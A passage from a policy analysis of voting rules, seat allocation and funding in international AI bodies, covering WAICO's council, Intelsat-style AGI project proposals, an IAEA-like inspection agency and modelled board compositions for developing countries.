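WAICO has only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions in plenary sessions of the member states, so there is no smaller governing board on which a member could gain a seat by paying. It elects a chairperson each year with regard to "equitable geographical distribution". The Council may set up subsidiary bodies, and if one became a steering committee, members would have to decide who sat on it.

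The Council tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. The table applies these rules to different numbers of members.

| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes to pass if only that many attend | Votes to pass if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

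Magliveras says the smallest possible majority among 29 members is 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 14 votes are needed. He also warns that a single vote could decide a matter in a three-member body, though only if one state stayed away and another abstained.

If all 38 signatories joined WAICO and voted, any 13 could block a decision, so the 13 African countries that had signed by the end of July could do so together. China could neither pass nor block a decision alone. By contrast, the founder of the Board of Peace can veto every decision that body makes.

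Companies cannot be members and so have no vote, although they can give money.

#### Two known ratifications

The agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Sputnik's *俄羅斯政府已批准關於成立世界人工智能合作組織的協定* (2026) reports that Russia published its acceptance on 18 November.

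Klerk.ru reports that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree accepting the agreement, so it has probably confused the two. WAICO does not yet legally exist unless a third state has ratified the agreement unnoticed.

States that ratify early will have more say over WAICO's rules than those that wait, whatever they pay. The Council will write its own rules of procedure, set the dues and decide on later applications. If WAICO started with three members, including China and Russia, those two could settle all of this over the third's objection. Later members could change the rules, but they would need two-thirds of the votes.

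Magliveras worries that the organisation might stay this small and become little more than an arrangement between two states. The number of signatories makes that unlikely, though signing is much easier than ratifying.

#### Who will pay

The Council will set members' dues according to their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. It may also consider members' economic development and capacity to pay. Members that contribute more do not get extra votes.

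The choice of scale could still hurt poor members. The postal union has ten contribution classes, from 50 units down to one, and the least developed countries can pay half a unit. Its largest contributors pay 100 times as much as its smallest, compared with more than 20,000 times in the UN's regular budget. If WAICO copied the postal scale without adjustment, its poorest members would carry a much larger share of the costs than they do at the UN. Nobody has set a budget yet, so the sums may be small.

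WAICO can also accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and can earn income from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not restrict or distort the organisation's aims. This is a better safeguard against earmarking than many UN agencies have. Magliveras presumes that "governments" means those of non-members. If he is right, it is unclear whether an extra gift from China would need the Council's approval.

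#### What China gains as host and funder

China has one vote, but it will also host the headquarters in Shanghai. Its officials will be close to the Secretariat every day, while an African country with a small diplomatic service may have nobody there. A host government also controls visas. In 2025, the United States refused visas to Palestinian officials who wanted to attend the UN General Assembly in New York.

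Projects are probably a larger source of influence. *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that President Xi Jinping has confirmed China will fund 5,000 AI research projects, as well as training programmes and cooperation centres. If China runs these itself, WAICO's members will have no vote on which countries benefit. A government hoping for one of these centres may also hesitate to oppose China in the Council, much as elected members of the UN Security Council have had reason to please the United States.

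China also has commercial interests. It had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). It would be the obvious supplier for members that want AI products. This could serve both sides, since many members want cheap models and have few alternatives. But a country that builds its public services on Chinese models will find it harder to disagree with China about standards.

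Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table". The Business Times reports that Western critics tend to see WAICO as a show. It is too early to tell whether they are right, because the organisation has not yet taken a decision. Its formal rules are more equal than those of the IMF or the World Bank, and the test will be whether members ever use them to refuse something China wants.

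### American proposals

In May 2026 OpenAI backed the idea of an international AI body that the United States would lead and China would join. The body would include the two countries with the most advanced AI companies, which neither GPAI nor WAICO does. But a permanent leader has more power than a state with one reserved seat. The American claim to lead would rest mainly on the strength of companies like OpenAI, which would benefit if their government ran the body that set the rules.

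The US government has so far preferred looser arrangements. It started a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which 54 states had joined when Bulgaria's government decided to sign, according to 24 Chasa's *Присъединяваме се към инициатива на САЩ за сътрудничество в областта на AI*. The statement promotes investment, research and secure supplies of minerals, energy and computer chips. Because it is a declaration, not an organisation, it has no seats to allocate. Countries with minerals or chip factories presumably have the most bargaining power.

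On 26 September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI between their governments. If they agree on limits for the most advanced models, those limits could matter more than anything the larger bodies recommend, and no developing country apart from China will have taken part in the talks.

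## What each seating rule would do in a frontier AI body

Unlike most of today's AI bodies, a future one might inspect companies, spend billions of dollars or build frontier AI (the most capable systems). Large contributors would then have much more reason to ask for seats and votes.

### What contributors could offer

Most of the computing power for frontier AI is in two countries. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of it has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Few governments could match these companies' spending. Curl noted in 2024 that the technology giants planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, whereas the UN's regular budget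 for 2026 is $3.45 billion.

Contributors could therefore offer computing time, chips, staff or access to unreleased models instead of cash, and these are hard to value. Suppose a company donates computing time that costs it $40 million to supply but would sell for $100 million. If the body counts the sale price, the company gets two and a half times as much credit per dollar spent as a government that pays cash.

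Chips also lose importance quickly. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a state that held 10 per cent of the total and added nothing would hold 3 per cent a year later and less than 1 per cent after two years. The Global Environment Facility counts every payment since 1991 towards a state's votes. A body that counted chips the same way would greatly overvalue old ones.

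The body would also have to decide whether a company's gifts count toward its home country's contribution. If they did, the US government could gain votes without paying anything. The simplest answer is to count only what a government itself provides.

Taking money from companies creates a further problem, because the regulator would depend on the businesses it is supposed to check. Curl suggests charging AI companies for compulsory audits. He estimates that about 45 companies could afford to build their own large models and that each could pay around $200,000. This would raise $9 million a year, or between 2 and 18 per cent of what he expects an enforcement body to cost. Members would have to cover the rest, which limits the companies' influence over the body. A compulsory fee is also safer than a donation, which a company can withdraw. But if the fee rose with computing capacity, the five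 largest owners of that capacity would pay most of it, and the regulator might hesitate to upset them.

### An AGI project modelled on Intelsat

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a group of governments develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. He bases the project on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites.

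The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are essential to making advanced chips. Members would invest in the project and stop training frontier models outside it. Their votes would depend on their equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
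|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half in equal shares and half by population | Not specified |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Four founders could therefore block a major decision that the United States wanted.

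The second condition, the founders' consent, matters because companies would hold equity without votes, partly to make the project more acceptable to governments. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and only the remaining equity counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 parts, or 67.5 per cent. That is just over two-thirds, so the founders' consent would be the only formal check on the United States. MacAskill includes this consent in his summary but not in his draft treaty.

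He does add checks that do not depend on votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders from every founder would have access to switches that could shut down all the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock it.

No developing country is a founder, though China and others could buy equity later. A country that has not bought equity would be in good standing if it did not attack members or train frontier models without permission. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

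If about 185 countries shared the reserved 10 per cent, The Gambia would get roughly 0.03 per cent of the equity, close to its 0.04 per cent of the votes at the IMF. It would get no board seat, because only countries providing more than 1 per cent of the investment would have one. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. One per cent of that is $10 billion, several times The Gambia's yearly national income.

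The 1 per cent rule could exclude some founders. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent in proportion to their UN dues, New Zealand would have 0.2 per cent and the Netherlands 0.8 per cent. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers cannot currently replace, so a rule based on money could leave out one of the states the project most needs. Counting equipment as a contribution might solve this.

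MacAskill calls his list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from controlling AGI alone. He argues that the United States would join only if it kept most of the power, and that a small group could reach agreement faster. He only tentatively favours an international project, because it could be slow and bureaucratic and could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He also expects many details of his proposal to be wrong.

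### What Intelsat's members changed in 1973

MacAskill's voting shares resemble Intelsat's first agreement more than its second. In 1964 the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. On 14 kinds of important decision it also needed allies with another 12.5 per cent of the votes. US officials had kept developing countries out of the talks because they expected these countries to demand one vote for each state, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

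The first agreement was temporary. The second, which took effect in 1973, was much better for small investors. Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces that agreement's rules for the board. Each member with a large enough investment had a governor, and smaller ones could combine their investments to get one. Any five small investors from the same region could also share a governor, however little they had invested, but the board could have at most five governors of this kind.

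No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the board divided any excess equally among the others. On a board of 25, a country with 52 per cent of the investment would have lost 12 percentage points, and each of the other 24 governors would have gained half a point, so a regional group with 0.25 per cent of the investment would have had 0.75 per cent of the votes.

The 1973 rules also removed the largest investor's veto. A decision could pass with two-thirds of the votes and the support of at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, regardless of their voting shares. On a board of 25, the United States would therefore have needed three other governors to help it block a proposal.

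The United States agreed to accept weaker terms later because it wanted to start quickly and expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. It may refuse a similar bargain on AGI if it expects its lead to grow. But it relies on allies for chips far more than it did for satellites, which gives those allies leverage that most developing countries lack.

Intelsat's pricing rules may have helped poor countries more than their votes did. Intelsat could not charge them more than other countries, so they also benefited when competition in rich countries forced prices down. An AGI project could adopt a similar rule for access to its models, which would help even countries with no seat.

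### An inspection agency and an allied project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, check that companies and states follow them, and help members use AI and share its benefits. Only states that met the standards could import advanced chips in bulk.

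Belfield does not set out board seats or votes. He expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, because of hostility between the US and China, Chinese anger at American chip controls and fears of spying. He recognises that including every state with frontier AI could stop them from undercutting each other on safety. Without China, the agency's standards would not bind the second-largest AI power, and developing countries would have to accept rules written by richer states or lose access to chips.

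Belfield considers voting rules for a separate project, in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier AI together. The members could decide by consensus, by one vote each, or by a mixture of equal and contribution-based votes like the IMF's. Belfield thinks all three could cause deadlock or let the other members outvote the United States, so he expects the US government to make the decisions and consult the other members, who could object or leave.

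Belfield's comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts allies into three tiers by how much they pay. A higher tier brings more technology, better chances of contracts and earlier delivery. Contributing more can therefore bring a state privileges even in a project with no formal votes. He leaves open what poorer countries would get, but suggests they might bargain over the data that companies use to train models, or over the risk to everyone if people misuse AI in countries with weak safeguards.

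### Dues without extra votes

Curl would separate members' voting power from their payments so that developing countries could have a fuller say. His example is the physics laboratory CERN. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member has one vote, and its dues depend on its national income over three years. The council can cap any member's share of a programme's costs and reduce the dues of members with low income per person.

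Members can also choose most of the programmes they join. They pay only for the programmes they join, and normally vote only on matters that affect those programmes. This stops states that have not joined a project from spending other members' money on it. In an AI body, however, the same rule would deny a vote on the most important programmes to countries that could not afford to join them, unless the body let those countries join for little or nothing.

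Dues can be based on something other than national income. Curl suggests charging those who benefit most, much as the International Maritime Organization charges by the size of a country's merchant fleet. A research body might charge by the number of researchers from each country. At CERN, Italy would then pay more than Germany, because Italy supplies 16.1 per cent of the staff and Germany 9.3 per cent. If an AI body charged by computing capacity, the United States would owe 72 per cent of the budget before any cap and still have one vote.

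The United States would probably not agree to that. European states founded CERN, and its convention bans military work and requires it to publish its results, so a state that loses a vote there risks little. A state that lost a vote on frontier AI might have to share technology that has military uses. Curl himself thinks a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle for an enforcement body than a lack of money. The few countries that control the supply of chips can already set export rules together, so they have little reason to hand that power to an agency.

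### Five rules for a board of 30

Suppose all 193 UN members joined an AI body with a 30-seat board. The effect of each seating rule can be estimated under these assumptions:

- Contributions follow the scale of assessments that the UN General Assembly set for 2025 to 2027.
- Computing capacity follows Epoch AI's estimate of 72 per cent for the United States, 10 per cent for China and 18 per cent for everyone else.
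- The five UN regional groups share elected seats roughly by their number of members. Of 30 seats, Africa and Asia-Pacific get eight each, Latin America and the Western group five each, and Eastern Europe four. Of 25 seats, they get seven, seven, four, four and three.
- A country counts as developing if the World Bank did not class it as high-income in the year to June 2026. There are 129 such countries, including China.
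- Developing countries win elected seats in proportion to their number in each group, rounded to whole seats. China always has a seat.
- With equal blocks, high-income countries fill the 15 donor seats and developing countries, including China, fill the 15 recipient seats.

| Rule | United States | Developing countries with China | Developing countries without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five top-donor seats and 25 elected by region | 1 seat | 17 seats (57%) | 16 seats (53%) |
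| Votes by contribution | 22% of votes | 29.6% of votes | 9.6% of votes |
| Equal donor and recipient blocks | 1 seat | 15 seats (50%) | 14 seats (47%) |
| Seats by computing capacity | 22 seats | 3 to 8 seats (10–27%) | 0 to 5 seats (0–17%) |
| All 30 elected by region | Not guaranteed | 19 seats (63%) | 18 seats (60%) |

Reserving five seats for top donors would take only two seats from the other developing countries. But it would leave them with 16 seats, the smallest possible majority, so they would lose a vote if one of them stayed away. The donor seats would go to the United States, China, Japan, Germany and Britain. If the body also counted voluntary contributions across the UN system, as the Peacebuilding Commission does, Sweden would replace China, based on 2019–2021 figures.

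Votes by contribution would do far more damage. The 128 developing countries other than China would together have less than half as many votes as the United States. The G7 countries and South Korea would together hold 50.2 per cent, enough to pass anything that needs a simple majority. An 85 per cent threshold, like the IMF's, would give the United States and China a veto each, but no other country would have one. Basic votes could correct this, but only if they made up a much larger share of the total than at the IMF. For the 128 to reach a third of the votes, that share would have to be about 42 per cent.

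The UN scale shows what states owe, which can differ greatly from what they pay. The United States has large arrears, whereas China had paid its 2025 regular dues in full by the end of October 2025, according to Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget* (2025). If votes were proportional to payments, and the United States paid nothing while everyone else paid in full, China would have 25.6 per cent of the votes. A body that ranks donors should therefore rank them by the money it has received.

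With equal blocks, the main dispute would be over China's place. If China moved to the donor side, the other developing countries would gain its seat and fill all 15 recipient seats. China might resist the move to avoid taking on a donor's obligations.

#### Why computing capacity is a poor basis for seats

Allocating seats by computing capacity would give the United States almost three-quarters of the board. The 18 per cent for all other countries comes to five seats. The table gives ranges because the estimate does not divide that share between rich and developing countries.

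China's number of seats would also depend on how the body measured computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which would give China two seats. The 10 per cent in the table would give it three. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on where large clusters of chips were located in May 2025, put China's share at 15 per cent, which would give it four or five.

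All of these figures are uncertain. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks may have made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese computing clusters as minimums because little information is public. A government would have a reason to reveal more if it wanted seats, but to hide its chips if it feared export controls.

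A country does not necessarily control the AI supercomputers on its territory, either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of these machines remotely through cloud services. A developing country that hosts data centres for foreign companies could win a seat while its own researchers had little access to the machines.

A cap like Intelsat's would help. If no state could hold more than 40 per cent of the board, the United States would have 12 seats. If the other ten went to regional elections, developing countries other than China would gain about six.

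### Which rule suits which task

The cost of an AI body depends heavily on its task. Curl estimated yearly costs from the budgets of 20 existing organisations. The next table divides his totals according to the UN scale.

| Task | Total yearly cost | United States | India | The Gambia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice | $5–50 million | $1.1–11 million | $55,000–553,000 | $50–500 |
| Standards and enforcement | $50–500 million | $11–110 million | $0.6–5.5 million | $500–5,000 |
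| Sharing benefits, or joint research | $1–10 billion each | $220 million–2.2 billion | $11–111 million | $10,000–100,000 |

The first two tasks are cheap enough to fund through members' ordinary dues. Offering seats to donors makes more sense for the expensive tasks, where a body may need voluntary contributions.

#### Scientific advice

A panel of independent experts from every region, with no seats given in return for payment, suits this task best. The UN's new scientific panel already works much like this. Readers might distrust findings about AI risks if the states or companies with the most to lose had paid for seats.

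Large AI powers may ignore such a panel, and companies may withhold evidence that only they have. The panel could let governments and companies submit evidence and comment on drafts without giving them a vote. It should pay its experts. Curl notes that volunteers on the UN's climate panel have called their workload unsustainable, and AI reports would have to come out more often. Unpaid work also favours experts whose employers can spare them, and those experts are more likely to come from rich countries.

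#### Safety standards and inspection

The United States and China need seats on an inspection body, because its rules would achieve little without those two countries. A modified version of the atomic energy agency's board would suit such a body. Of its 30 seats, ten could go to the ten states most important to frontier AI, and regional groups could elect the other 20. If the ten states were China and nine high-income countries, other developing countries would hold about 14 of the elected seats.

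The definition of importance should include chipmaking as well as computing capacity, so that the Netherlands and South Korea would qualify. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, but Taiwan is harder to include because it is not a UN member and China would object to its having a state's seat. MacAskill would let Taiwan join his project later as "Chinese Taipei".

This arrangement gives a third of the board's seats to the states with the most to inspect. The body could limit the conflict of interest by letting its staff order inspections without the board's approval, and by excluding a state from votes on its own compliance. New standards could require separate majorities among the ten and the elected members, so that neither group could impose rules on the other. Companies would pay a compulsory fee into the general budget and have no vote.

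Some developing countries may see little benefit in joining a body that mostly inspects American and Chinese companies. Belfield proposes that the body also help members use the technology, as the IAEA does. The IAEA had 178 members when he wrote, many of them without a nuclear power station. Such help will attract members only if it has a reliable budget, since donors could otherwise fund inspections and neglect it.

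#### A fund for developing countries

Giving donors and recipients equal numbers of seats, and letting each group veto the other's proposals, suits a fund that pays for training, data and computing power, such as the $3 billion fund that António Guterres proposed. However, some donors would give less or earmark more of their contributions.

Gifts from companies need particular care, because a country that builds its health service on one company's free models may later have to pay whatever that company charges. The fund could value these gifts at their cost to the company, cap each company's share, and let recipients choose their supplier. If companies must have a voice, they could share one seat in the donor block, as businesses do at the Global Fund.

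The recipient block would also need reserved seats for the poorest countries. Otherwise India, Brazil and Indonesia, which already have AI industries, could take much of the money. China could choose which block to join, but if it joined the recipients it should not be able to draw on the fund.

#### Joint development

A laboratory for safety research could use CERN's rule of one vote for each member and dues based on income. Curl thinks research on AI risks would cost less than a full frontier laboratory, because researchers can mostly test and adjust existing models. Its results would also be easier to share. The most likely problem with participation is that large payers would join only the programmes they liked, so the basic research programme should be compulsory for all members.

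Building frontier AI is different because it costs so much and has military uses. On the UN scale, The Gambia's share of a $1 trillion project would be $10 million. Governments that put in hundreds of billions will almost certainly insist that votes be allocated by investment. Intelsat's 1973 rules fit this case better than its 1964 rules. They keep large investors in control of most business, but they also cap the largest investor's vote, reserve seats for groups of small investors, and let a near-unanimous board overrule the largest investor.

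The United States might stay out on those terms, and Belfield plausibly predicts that it would keep the final decision for itself. If so, developing countries should put less effort into winning a few votes and more into securing guarantees that do not depend on votes. These could include fair prices for access, a fixed share of profits, and the right to have their own experts test a model before its release. They would be most likely to get these guarantees before the project starts, while its founders still want them to give up training their own frontier models.
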